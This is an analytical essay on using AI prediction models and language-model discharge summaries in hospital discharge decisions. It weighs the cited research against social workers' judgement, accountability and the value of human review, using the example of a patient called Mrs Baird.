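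### Combining the clinician's assessment with the model's

Clinicians at the Southampton hospital are supposed to record an expected discharge pathway within 24 hours of admission, but they did so for only 47% of stays in the test data. For those stays, Duckworth and colleagues compared the clinician's prediction with the model's and with a hybrid of the two.

The hybrid uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a weight. It combines the clinician's chosen pathway with the model's probabilities to calculate a new probability for each pathway. If the model gives home the highest probability but the clinician has spoken to the family and expects a short-term bed, the hybrid gives the bed a higher probability than the model did. The size of the increase depends on how well the clinicians' choices and the model's probabilities predicted where past patients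 went.

On the simple question of whether a patient would need any care after discharge, the model had a c-statistic of 0.915 and the hybrid 0.936. The paper gives a lower figure, 0.845, for the model's overall performance across the pathways. The results for individual pathways differ more:

| Where the patient went | Clinicians correct | Hybrid correct |
|---|---|---|
| Home, no new care (Pathway 0) | 98% | 88% |
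| Short-term community bed (Pathway 2) | 15% | 41% |
| New care home place (Pathway 3) | 40% | 49% |

Clinicians were also better than the model at recognising patients who would go home with support (Pathway 1). They rarely raised a false alarm, but on the first day they missed most of the people who would end up in a community bed or a care home. The hybrid found more of those people but still missed over half.

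Part of the difference arises because the researchers gave the less common pathways more weight in training, which makes the model err towards predicting too much care. Out of every 100 patients who went home without new care, the model alone wrongly predicted that 14 would need some, compared with 2 for clinicians. Duckworth and colleagues warn that such false alarms could make care places harder to arrange and delay other patients. But they also cite earlier research in which a wrong first assessment raised the odds of a delayed discharge almost fivefold for patients who ended up on Pathway 3.

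The hybrid may lose its advantage on a working ward. The study used past records from one hospital, where clinicians had made their judgements without seeing the model's prediction. Combining the judgements with the predictions helped because they were separate pieces of evidence. If clinicians see the prediction first and adjust their judgement towards it, the hybrid will in effect count the prediction twice. A hospital could avoid this by recording the clinician's judgement before displaying the prediction.

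Duckworth and colleagues also suggest using the model alone when nobody has made an assessment within 24 hours, as happened in more than half of the stays. That would give the discharge team a prediction to use, but the first prediction in those patients' records would then come from software. The hybrid is not human review either, because it uses a formula to weight the clinician's view.

### Where patients went and what they needed

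All these scores treat the place a patient went as the right answer. Suppose two women have the same needs after a hip operation. One is ready to leave when a home care agency has staff free, so she goes home. The other is ready a week later, when the agency has no staff free, so she goes to a nursing facility. The records label them differently despite their identical needs. A patient can also be labelled "home" because an insurer refused to pay for a planned nursing stay, or because the ward has always sent such patients home. A model trained on these records predicts what usually happens to patients like Mrs Baird, including what happens only because nothing better was available.

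In the Southampton data, the share of patients going home with support rose around March 2022, and the share going to new care home places fell. Duckworth and colleagues think a change in discharge policy was the likely reason. Patients' needs are unlikely to have shifted that abruptly. The year of admission was also among the model's important inputs, which the researchers attribute to policy and operating conditions at the time, including pandemic disruption. They recommend monitoring the model and retraining it periodically. Retraining would bring its predictions into line with current practice, whether or not that practice suits patients better.

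Earlier discharges can also influence later predictions directly. A patient's history of stays and discharges was the most important group of inputs in the Southampton model. If a man went to a care home for a few weeks last year because nobody could arrange home visits, that placement counts as evidence about where he will go this year.

Testing cannot reveal that a model has learned to predict unsuitable placements, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. In the study that England's guidance cites, many of the patients discharged late went to unsuitable settings. On such a test, a model trained on records like theirs would score higher for predicting those placements, and a social worker who argued for home instead would count as wrong.

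More information about patients' lives would improve discharge predictions but would not show what care each patient needs. Ren, Wang and colleagues analysed the records of 134,807 hospital patients in *Using machine learning to identify social determinants of health*, looking for social circumstances that predict discharge to a skilled nursing facility. If living alone were one such predictor, a hospital could use it to forecast demand for nursing places more accurately, but it still would not know whether a patient who lived alone needed a nursing facility or just someone to visit twice a day.

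Tools that predict discharge dates have a similar fault. If a model is trained on the dates patients left hospital, its predictions include the usual wait for a care worker or a form as well as the time needed to recover. Staff who plan around the predicted date may come to treat that wait as normal. Developers could instead train the model on the day a doctor judged each patient ready to leave, if the hospital recorded it reliably. For tools that predict destinations, they could ask professionals what each patient needed, but this would cost far more, and the answers would be less reliable the more the professionals disagreed.

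Once a hospital starts using a tool, the tool's predictions can also affect the next set of labels. Staff who see "nursing facility likely" apply for a place early and get one, and the patient goes there. Her record then matches the prediction and may help train the next version. The trial Small has in mind would also help here, since the outcomes of patients whose predictions stayed hidden would show where people go without the tool's influence.

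A forecast can still help with planning. A case manager who knows that most patients like the one in her care go to a nursing facility can start referrals on day two and cancel them if they aren't needed. She would be less justified in using the same forecast as evidence that this patient needs to go there.

### Summaries that doctors often prefer

Summary tools produce text, which can't be scored against a single label, so researchers ask doctors to rate the drafts or to choose between a draft and one written by a colleague.

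*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes how Stanford's tool, MedAgentBrief, drafts a summary in stages. A language model first writes a summary from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adds important information from each, and tags every new statement with the note it came from. A final pass checks for claims the notes do not support. The tags become citations, so a doctor can go straight from a sentence to its source.

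Eleven hospital doctors tried an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries for ten weeks in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Every night it emailed them new drafts, which totalled 1,274 and covered 384 discharges. The doctors used its text in 57% of those discharges. They also gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content (hallucinations) in 2. They judged that 88 of the 100 had no potential for harm even if left unedited. Only 12 of the 100 were drafts the doctors had decided not to use, so the ratings mostly describe the drafts they preferred.

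Writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026). In a pilot of a tool that drafts them, nearly a third of the doctors thought it saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but TechTarget reports an average saving of 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Average burnout scores fell, although the pilot had no comparison group. The small saving is mildly reassuring, since doctors who signed drafts without reading them would presumably have saved more time, but the logs cannot show how much of the remaining time doctors spent checking the drafts.

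In November 2026, Stony Brook University in New York announced a study comparing AI summaries of hospital stays with doctors' own. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, summarised 60 stays, and physician reviewers preferred the AI version in 95% of them, according to *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026). The stays lasted 7 to 21 days, and the reviewers included both hospital doctors and the primary care doctors who would receive such summaries, according to Head Topics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook*. Reviewers found fewer clinically relevant omissions in the AI versions, but no significant difference in the likelihood or severity of harm from errors. The preference therefore reflects clearer and more complete summaries, and the study does not establish that they were safer.

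A larger London study did find a difference in potential harm. Twelve doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing which a language model had written. They would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries, according to Imperial College London. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26% of the AI summaries received the study's higher scores for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 45% of the clinicians'. The patients' median age was 46 and their median stay was three days, so most of them were probably much simpler to discharge than Mrs Baird.

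These results are better than those from a year or two earlier. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a San Francisco study of 100 hospital stays, reviewers liked the physician and AI summaries equally, but the AI summaries were more likely to contain errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% omitted something clinically relevant, compared with 2% and 25% at Stanford. The settings and raters differed too much for an exact comparison, but hallucinations seem to be declining faster than omissions.

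### Why an omission is harder to notice

Readers can question a false statement because they can see it on the page. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that gave the wrong severity for a patient's narrowed heart valve. A doctor who doubted it could check it against the cardiology note. Stanford's citations make this kind of check quicker.

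Omissions are hard to spot because the rest of the summary can look correct. Another summary in the same San Diego study left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it. A reader who did not already know about the assessment would have had to go through the notes to find the omission, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Checking thirty statements against their sources may take ten minutes, but checking that a summary of a three-week stay leaves out nothing important could take hours.

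The ten doctors in San Diego reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors 5 times in their comments on 147 summaries. Their tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only a few notes at once, so the number of omissions is weak evidence about current software. Kahl and colleagues also found that doctors sometimes rated a summary positively and then criticised it in their written comments. A hospital that monitors quality by counting positive ratings could miss those complaints.

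Such counts are also likely to be too low, because doctors can report only the omissions they notice. The Stanford researchers argue that reviewers could identify the omissions in their pilot and that these did not change immediate treatment decisions. Many concerned stable long-term conditions or diagnoses that remained uncertain. But the reviewers were the hospital doctors handling those discharges, so they could supply missing facts from memory. A case manager, family doctor or insurer's reviewer who first learns about the patient from the summary cannot do this.

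The reviewers at Stony Brook had two summaries of every stay, so a fact that appeared in only one would stand out. A ward normally has one summary of each stay, which makes omissions harder to notice. Going back to doctors' own summaries would not solve this, since those had more omissions. However, a doctor who writes a summary has usually gone through the record and may act on something she left out, while a doctor who only checks a draft may never see it.

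A summary that leaves out the ambulance crew's note about Mrs Baird's husband has a gap of this kind. A prediction tool like NYU Langone's, which has run on a single admission note, would never receive the crew's note. A prediction made from a summary lacks whatever the summary left out, so the two can agree without confirming each other. Even a perfect summary covers only what someone wrote down, and social workers learn the rest by talking to the couple.

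Software can make some gaps visible by using fixed headings. Developers at DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, built a tool that summarises patients' social needs for discharge. Doctors and clinical social workers rated how it handled missing data, among other things. It scored 4.90 out of 5 after the developers used earlier ratings to improve it. Mrs Baird's case manager would spot an empty space under a heading about help at home more easily than the same gap in a fluent paragraph.

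## What social-work judgement adds and how reliable it is

If a summary has nothing under "help at home", someone has to ask. In hospital, this is often a social worker, who writes up the answers as a psychosocial assessment, an account of the person's wishes, relationships, home, money, risks and ability to cope. Social workers argue that software cannot replace the judgement behind these assessments. Their case is reasonable, but nearly a century of research on prediction gives reason to doubt professional judgement, and some of it casts doubt on interviews in particular.

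### What a social worker finds out on the ward

In its response to England's discharge guidance, BASW England, part of the British Association of Social Workers, says that hospital social workers explain the options and apply the law on mental capacity and safeguarding (protecting people from abuse and neglect). It argues that they also check that a plan follows the patient's wishes and restricts her freedom as little as possible.

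The social worker would start by asking Mrs Baird what she wants, but her first answer may be incomplete. The Welsh Parliament's *The role of local authorities in supporting hospital discharges* (2025) includes an interview with a patient who was unsure whether she was well enough to leave. She put pressure on herself to go, without any from staff, because she thought ten other people needed the bed. Mrs Baird might say she is happy to leave on Friday for the same reason.

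The patient's husband may be willing to look after her but unable to, and he may misjudge whether he can. A social worker can talk to him at visiting time, notice how often his wife has to prompt him, and ring a daughter or a neighbour.

The house and the couple's money matter too. Care & Repair, a Welsh charity that makes older people's homes safer, told the Welsh Parliament that it gets calls at three in the afternoon from staff who want a patient home that day but noticed a problem with the house only after arranging the care.

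Safeguarding concerns can rule out discharge home. *Utilization of social work in adult emergency departments*, a review of earlier research, describes social workers finding shelter places for patients who had come in after gender-based violence. If they could not find one, the patient went to an observation unit. Even if a prediction of "home" were statistically sound for such a patient, following it could return her to the person who hurt her.

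Assessing mental capacity often takes several people. A social worker on a stroke team told BASW England that the team assessed capacity jointly, with a doctor, a physiotherapist, an occupational therapist and a speech and language therapist. The speech and language therapist matters because patients who cannot get words out may still understand their choices well.

Finally, the social worker speaks up for the patient when the hospital wants to free the bed. Witnesses told the Welsh Parliament that during a "50 day challenge" to get people out of hospital, only a minority went back to their own homes. Many went to care homes as a temporary measure and stayed for good, because most care homes offer no rehabilitation and they lost their independence there. Waiting carries a similar risk. BASW England warns that even a short delay can remove the chance of going home, so that people end up in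 long-term care by default.

### Facts outside the record

The case for keeping a person in these decisions has four steps:

1. A safe discharge depends on facts about the patient's wishes, home and relationships.
2. Many of those facts are missing from the hospital record, or the people involved disagree about them.
3. Finding them out takes a conversation.
4. So an output drawn from the record cannot settle the discharge on its own.

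Mrs Baird's record says only "lives with husband". A model could be right about nine in ten patients with records like hers but wrong about her, and nobody could tell that from the record.

Some discharges depend less on such facts than others. A healthy man of 35 who has had his appendix out can usually go home without being asked about his marriage. One Welsh council told the charity Age Cymru that most of its hospital referrals "don't touch a social worker". In the Welsh Parliament, a minister defended "trusted assessors", who arrange care for people with simpler needs so that social workers can concentrate on the rest. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, provided someone sorts the patients correctly.

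Records have gaps, and they can be unreliable even on plain facts. *Inter-rater reliability of data elements from a prototype* (2008) compared two readings of 104 stroke patients' records for an American registry. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.38 for whether the patient had gone home and 0.00 for whether the patient had gone to a skilled nursing facility, though the second figure is unstable because very few patients had gone to one.

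Hospitals could fix some of this by requiring staff to ask every patient at admission, "Do you look after anyone at home?" The answer would have revealed the Bairds' problem on the first day, and software could use it. But a form can't record what nobody has thought about yet, such as whether Mrs Baird would let a stranger wash her.

Disagreement is harder to fix. *Prevalence of factors contributing to unplanned hospital readmission of older medical patients* (2023) reports a survey of readmitted older patients and their relatives. It asked whether the patient's inability to manage the symptoms or illness had contributed to the readmission. In 100 pairs, patient and relative gave the same answer 47% of the time, with a kappa of −0.07, which is no better than chance. People may answer differently after something has gone wrong. Even so, "can manage at home" in a record looks more like the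 opinion of the person asked than a fact.

Social workers' own notes would not resolve such disputes either. The Swiss study *Acute and transitional care or rehabilitation?* is based on such notes and cautions that the social workers wrote them afterwards, from memory and from a single point of view.

The step about conversation is the weakest, because a social worker need not be the one who talks to the family. A language model could phone them at seven in the evening, in their own language, and use the same questions with every household. It could also call about the patient who is thirty-first on the worklist, whom the social worker never reaches.

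Sarah Blackmore, an executive director at the regulator Social Work England, disagrees that such a tool could replace a social worker. Blackmore (2026) calls AI tools "very efficient memory banks" that cannot reason, feel or plan. That understates the abilities of programs whose summaries doctors often prefer to their colleagues' work, and social workers would be unwise to base their case on it. Blackmore also points to relationships, which can take months or years to build, but hospital social workers rarely have that long. According to the British Geriatrics Society, a patient who has had the same community social worker for years will usually be given one they don't know on admission, who starts the assessment again.

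A phone interview would still miss things. A man with early dementia may explain fluently that he manages fine, and only someone in the room would see his wife's expression as he says it. A woman who is afraid of her son will not say so while he is listening. Some people, though, might confide in a program sooner than in an official. A hospital could let software ask the routine questions and send a person wherever the answers seem doubtful.

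### What is left when the facts are in

Even complete information would not be enough to decide where Mrs Baird should go. A rehabilitation bed would lower her risk of another fall, but it would leave her husband alone or put him in a care home, perhaps for good. How much risk to accept so that they can live together depends on what matters to her. The choice is usually hers, but people often work out what they want by talking to someone who knows the options and is willing to argue a little.

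Social workers also negotiate, which changes the facts that any prediction depends on. The social worker may persuade the daughter to stay for a fortnight, get the council to pay for someone to sit with Mr Baird, and persuade the ward to wait until Monday. BASW England lists resolving disputes between patients and relatives as one of social workers' particular skills. Software could suggest the compromise and draft the emails, but the daughter and the council still have to agree, and they are more likely to agree if the person asking can make promises in return and keep them.

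When the plan goes wrong, Mrs Baird needs somebody she can go back to, who has to explain it and put it right.

Discharge decisions need facts that are not in the record. That is a good reason not to let a prediction based on the record settle a discharge, but a weaker reason to insist that a social worker collect every fact. The case for involving a person is stronger when someone has to weigh one good against another, negotiate, or be accountable to the patient.

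### Formulas against professionals

Psychologists call it clinical prediction when a person weighs the gathered facts in their head, and statistical or mechanical prediction when a formula, table or program combines them in a fixed way.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of informal and formal prediction back to 1928. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour for 3,000 released prisoners in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

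Paul Meehl, a psychologist, made the subject famous in 1954 with a book that reviewed about 20 such studies. The formula matched or beat the professionals in all of them. By 1996 there were 136 studies. Grove and Meehl counted a clear win when one side led by roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Professionals clearly better | 8 |

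The professionals included social workers as well as doctors and psychologists. Experience and training made little difference to the result. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information the formula used and more, which should have helped them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

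It also reports that professionals did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. For example, in a 1943 experiment that Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. An equation using one test score and the school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. An interview may bring out a crucial fact, but it also leaves a strong impression of the person, which the interviewer can give too much weight.

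Success rates matter to individuals, though social workers might reply that they deal with a unique person and not an average. Grove and Meehl ask what you would think of a doctor who recommended a risky operation but refused to give its success rate because you were unique. Choosing care also involves prediction, despite the common reply that professionals want to change what happens, not predict it. Anyone who chooses a rehabilitation bed over home is predicting that the bed gives better odds. I can't see how Mrs Baird's social worker could arrange a sitter without making the same kind of prediction.

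The research has limits when applied to hospital discharge. Grove and Meehl left out studies in which each side had information that the other lacked, but this is usual in a hospital, where the model may have years of coded history and the social worker has spoken to the family. The studies also needed an outcome that someone could check later, such as a parole violation or a college grade, whereas hospitals record where a patient went but not whether it was the right place. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) adds that many reviews pool medicine with finance and education, which makes their findings hard to apply in a clinic.

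*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) reports that several scholars have proposed having people choose what to look at and models combine it. Grove and Meehl would let a formula include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn". Mrs Baird's social worker could enter "husband able to help: no" and let the formula combine it with the record, much as the Southampton hybrid used the clinician's choice of pathway. This would probably predict her destination better than the record alone. It would work less well for circumstances so rare that the formula has hardly any past cases to learn from.

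The same dispute arises over patients leaving psychiatric hospitals. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020) reports that clinical guidelines advise against structured suicide prediction models and recommend a full psychosocial assessment instead. Critics say the models flag many people who would never die by suicide and miss most of those who do. In response, the paper raises the question of whether clinicians' evaluations are any more accurate, which defenders of psychosocial assessment should answer.

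### How far professionals disagree

If two careful professionals would send Mrs Baird to different places, where she goes depends partly on who is on duty. *Standard-of-care vs expert-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* (Leinert, Brefka and colleagues, 2025) compared actual destinations with expert recommendations for 169 surgical patients aged 70 or over at a German university hospital. A geriatrician, a doctor who specialises in older people, visited each patient in the last three days of the stay and recorded a recommended destination, which the surgical team could not see. The actual destination differed from the recommendation in 27% of cases. The experts recommended geriatric wards and rehabilitation more often than patients were sent there, and home or a nursing home less often.

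Within three months, 24% of the patients in the mismatched group were back in hospital, compared with 10% of the others. The mismatched patients were frailer to begin with, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for frailty. The geriatricians' judgement may look better than it was, because they reassessed their recommendations at the end of the study, when they could see the three-month results. Some mismatches may also have arisen because the surgeons wanted a rehabilitation place but could not get one.

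Agreement was lower still in a British forensic psychiatry service, which treats people who may be a danger to others. *Triage, decision-making and follow-up of patients referred to a UK forensic service* compared the decisions of the clinician who had assessed each patient with those of a panel that used a structured scoring tool. The two agreed on whether to admit in 66% of 162 cases. In 51 of the 55 disagreements, the clinician wanted to admit and the panel did not. Meeting the patient may have made clinicians too cautious, or the panel may have missed what they had seen, but the figures don't show which.

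Both studies mainly tested doctors, but there is no obvious reason to expect much more agreement among social workers. The Swiss researchers who read social workers' notes say discharge decisions are prone to bias, and want hospitals to train social workers as well as physicians to make them.

Structured tools can reduce this element of luck. Without one, a patient with an articulate daughter may get a long discussion, and a patient who needs an interpreter may get five minutes. A fixed set of questions at least ensures that staff ask both of them about stairs, money and who else lives in the house. Blackmore worries instead that software trained on biased data will wrongly mark some people as "low priority" or ignore their culture. That can happen, but auditors can check for it by running a formula on thousands of past cases and comparing the results for different groups, which they cannot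 do with a social worker's judgement.

Social workers' own assessments are still needed when they use a tool of this kind. Reamer (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Social Work*, warns that misdiagnosis may follow if they rely on an AI-generated assessment without also making an independent one.

### Do patients do better with a social worker?

The best evidence of benefit comes from American nursing facilities. *The Impact of Social Workers on Post-Acute Care Discharge Outcomes* (Roberts, Bowblis and Smith, 2019) used national data on Medicare patients from 2011 to 2015. Where qualified social workers made up more of the social service staff, patients were more likely to go home within 30 days, rather than return to hospital or stay in the facility. The study used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just either side of a cut-off, where they should otherwise be much alike,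 so its evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of good and bad facilities. But it covers the stage after hospital, and it counts going home as a success regardless of how the patient fared there.

*Social work practice and outcomes in rehabilitation* (Freymüller, Knoop and Meyer-Feil, 2024) reports that studies of social workers' interventions have found positive effects, negative effects and no effect. The results may be mixed partly because social workers get the difficult cases, so their patients can look worse off than patients who didn't need a social worker.

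In Wales, a single participant at an event held by the Welsh Parliament's committee reported a two-week difference in delays between two councils they worked with. Only one of the councils had a social worker in the hospital's discharge team, but the two may also differ in other ways, such as how many care workers they can find. Still, a health board that runs hospitals told the committee that having social workers there was "incredibly effective", and it has less of a professional interest in that conclusion than social workers do.

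### A weak position in the team

Social workers often become involved late or not at all. The British Geriatrics Society told the Welsh Parliament that social workers often have no part in a patient's care until the patient is ready to leave hospital. Social workers in Wales reported that fewer of them had worked in hospitals since the pandemic. In England, social work assessments in hospital have become much less common since the national move to "discharge to assess" in 2020, according to Community Care, a news site for the profession, even though official guidance calls the role "vital".

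Assessing people after they leave hospital has advantages, because a patient's own kitchen is a better place than a ward to find out whether she can cook. But it depends on someone following up to do the assessment. The head of a group representing Welsh councils' adult services told the committee that people in temporary placements can get lost, because the priority is to get the next patient out of hospital.

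BASW England complains that people are still confused about what social workers offer, and says that those based in hospitals found it much easier to challenge clinicians than those who had to telephone from outside. It also wants social workers to keep some tie to a council, so that they stay independent enough to object. That tie creates another difficulty because councils pay for much of the care. BASW England raises a possible conflict of interest over funding in Croydon, where one "blended assessor" does the jobs of both social worker and health service discharge coordinator. Mrs Baird's advocate on the ward may likewise work for the council that would have to pay for her husband's sitter.

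The Welsh committee recommended that the government strengthen its guidance to require social workers on every hospital discharge team. It did not propose giving them a veto, so a consultant who needs the bed could listen to the objections of Mrs Baird's social worker and still discharge her.

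## Why someone must be answerable for the decision

The case for human review has so far rested on what software may get wrong or leave out. Suppose a future program had neither problem. It phones Mr Baird, detects his confusion, finds out which agencies have staff free and recommends the plan that gives the couple the best chance of a good year. There would still be three arguments for involving a person, though each is open to a serious objection. The hospital owes Mrs Baird reasons she can dispute, someone should have to answer for the plan if it fails, and she should get a hearing from someone who can change it.

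### Reasons a patient can dispute

A hospital that decides where Mrs Baird goes next should be able to justify the decision to her. She can dispute the justification only if it gives the actual reasons for the decision, and a probability does not. "Most patients with records like yours go home" describes other people, whereas "You can go home because your husband will help you at night" is a claim about her that she can easily refute if it is wrong. So, the argument goes, someone has to give her reasons she could refute, and stand by them.

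But software can write reasons too. A language model could send Mrs Baird a clear page in large print and answer her questions at midnight, which few consultants would do, but the page may not describe how the system reached its result. Suppose a prediction model with no information about relatives predicts "home", and a language model then writes a letter that mentions her husband's help because it sounds like a good reason. She can prove the letter wrong, but the prediction will stay the same because it was never based on her husband's help.

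People also do this. A consultant who needs the bed may tell Mrs Baird that she will recover better at home, and may even believe it. Her protection is an assurance that somebody will reopen the decision if the reason for it turns out to be false. In principle a program could do that too, so this argument supports a right to a true explanation and a fresh review more strongly than a right to have a human involved.

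Insisting on reasons can also leave patients worse off. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI workshop for the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the regulators of health professionals in the UK and of social workers in England. In one scenario, a hospital's AI marks a tumour on a scan where Lewis, a radiographer, can see nothing, and it can't explain why. It may have detected a change too early for the human eye. Hospital policy allows staff to follow the AI, and the patient wants medication. If the AI has a good record, the patient might sensibly prefer its unexplained answer to a worse one with reasons. A hospital has less excuse for not giving reasons in a discharge decision, where the considerations are mostly stairs, money and relatives, all of which the patient can understand.

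### Someone with something to lose

If Mr Baird wanders out of the house on Saturday night, somebody should have to explain what went wrong, help to put it right and, if they were careless, face a penalty. Penalties work only on those who have something to lose, such as a doctor, nurse or social worker who could lose the right to practise. A hospital can correct or remove a program but can't punish it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of blame after accidents with automated systems, Elish (2019) accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because nobody can hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. Having to answer for a decision also matters beforehand, because a nurse whose registration is at stake has a reason to look again and a respectable ground for refusing to sign.

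The alternative is to hold an organisation liable. A hospital can pay compensation and a developer can fix the fault for every patient, but a nurse can do neither. Elish describes the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Only the patients' reports of pain suggested that anything was wrong. The lawsuits rightly targeted the manufacturer, since punishing a technician would have left the fault in every machine.

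Organisational liability is often the better remedy, but it can fail patients whose injuries would bring little compensation. A hospital that frees beds with a discharge tool might save more than it pays to the few patients who sue, and could come to treat those payments as a running cost. A social worker who is personally answerable for what happens to Mrs Baird can't offset harm to her against the beds freed. There is a good case for having both forms of liability, with the organisation answerable for the tool, the staffing and the default settings, and the professional for any judgement that was really hers to make.

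### A hearing before the decision

The discharge will change Mrs Baird's life and her husband's, so they should both be able to speak before someone else decides it. Speaking is worth little unless the listener can change the result. Mrs Baird should be heard even if the program already has every fact she could offer, because she is a party to the decision and not just a source of data. In England, most of the choice about support is legally hers, and she can hardly exercise it if nobody asks her.

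Having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee that patients will be heard. In another of the PSA's scenarios, a dental clinic handles all enquiries and bookings through chatbots and apps, and a person reviews every contact. A patient called Angus rings about an appointment, but the AI can't understand his accent. He doesn't get an appointment and ends up in an emergency department with a problem a dentist should have treated. A later check finds that many people with strong regional accents, or whose first language is not English, had given up trying to reach the clinic.

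Better speech recognition would solve Angus's problem, and some patients don't want a hearing. A healthy man who has had his appendix out may well prefer a fast and correct answer to a conversation about his feelings. The hospital can respect that by offering a hearing that he can decline in a few seconds. It should be more careful with a frail patient who thinks other people need her bed, because she may decline out of politeness. Mrs Baird can't decline on her husband's behalf, and his life may change more than hers. Anyone who chooses the fast answer also has to trust that it is correct.

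### When the software is better than the doctor

That trust may be well placed, and if it is, insisting on a person looks harder to defend. Patients care most that the decision turns out well. If software is right more often than professionals are, letting professionals change its answers may, on balance, make them worse. Some patients would then suffer avoidable harm so that others could have reasons, a hearing and a named person to complain about.

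Microsoft has produced strong evidence that software can be the better diagnostician. Its study appeared in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026, and the company announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system, MAI-DxO, works in steps, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It decides what to ask the patient, orders tests in the light of the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results for two sets of simulated cases:

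| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference materials. On the hard cases, a physician who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would have lowered its score from 83% to 36%. To improve on the system, she would have to recognise when it was wrong.

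*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. MAI-DxO is a single language model playing a panel of five doctors, one of whom is assigned to look for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

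UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the physicians worked alone, without the specialists or teams who usually handle cases this hard. The gap between the physicians and the system is still very large. Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, and Microsoft's panel added about four percentage points while cutting the estimated cost of tests. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit without a special product. The result also weakens the common defence of professionals that software can only process what somebody feeds it, because this system chose its own questions.

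The results apply less well to discharge than they might seem to. When a doctor or an AI asks for information that isn't in the case file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible answer that fits the rest of the case. This is a sensible way to test diagnosis, because replying "not available" would hint that the question was off track. In a simulated discharge, it could remove the fact that matters. If the file said only "lives with husband" and the AI asked whether he could look after her, the gatekeeper might well say that he could.

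A diagnosis can also be checked against a reference answer, though an imperfect one. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed a subset of 71 emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. The researchers had selected patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which would probably exclude someone who came in mainly because the relative caring for her could no longer cope. The study did not score whether treatment was safe or what happened to patients later, which is what a discharge decision is about.

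Inc. Russia reports that in a planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, real patients will receive their usual care, including the usual discharge decision. Those who consent will also get the system's recommendations, which researchers will compare with the doctors' decisions. If the comparison covers discharge, it will show how often the system agrees with doctors, but not which was right when they differ.

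Part of a discharge decision is predicting what will happen, such as whether Mrs Baird will fall again or come back to hospital. The accuracy objection is strong here, and a professional who can't predict these outcomes more accurately than the software should normally accept its estimate. But a better estimate of the risk does not settle how much of it she should accept, which is still her choice.

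### What waiting for review does to patients

Review can also harm patients by making them wait. If Mrs Baird is ready on Friday afternoon and the only person who can approve her plan returns on Monday, she spends three more nights in a hospital bed, with the risks of a delayed discharge. Her husband and the patient who needs the bed next also wait. Anyone who defends human review on grounds of safety has to count these harms.

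A rough calculation shows when review is worth the wait. Let *p* be the share of the software's plans that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *d* the average delay that review adds, in days. Let *H* be the harm done by a wrong plan, measured as the number of extra days in hospital that would be equally bad. If reviewers never spoil a good plan, review prevents more harm than it causes when

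*p* × *c* × *H* > *d*

With invented figures, the harm of a wrong plan has to exceed these thresholds:

| Wrong plans (*p*) | Corrected by reviewers (*c*) | Added delay (*d*) | A wrong plan must be worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | Half a day | 10 extra days in hospital |
| 2% | 50% | Half a day | 50 extra days in hospital |
| 2% | 50% | A tenth of a day | 10 extra days in hospital |

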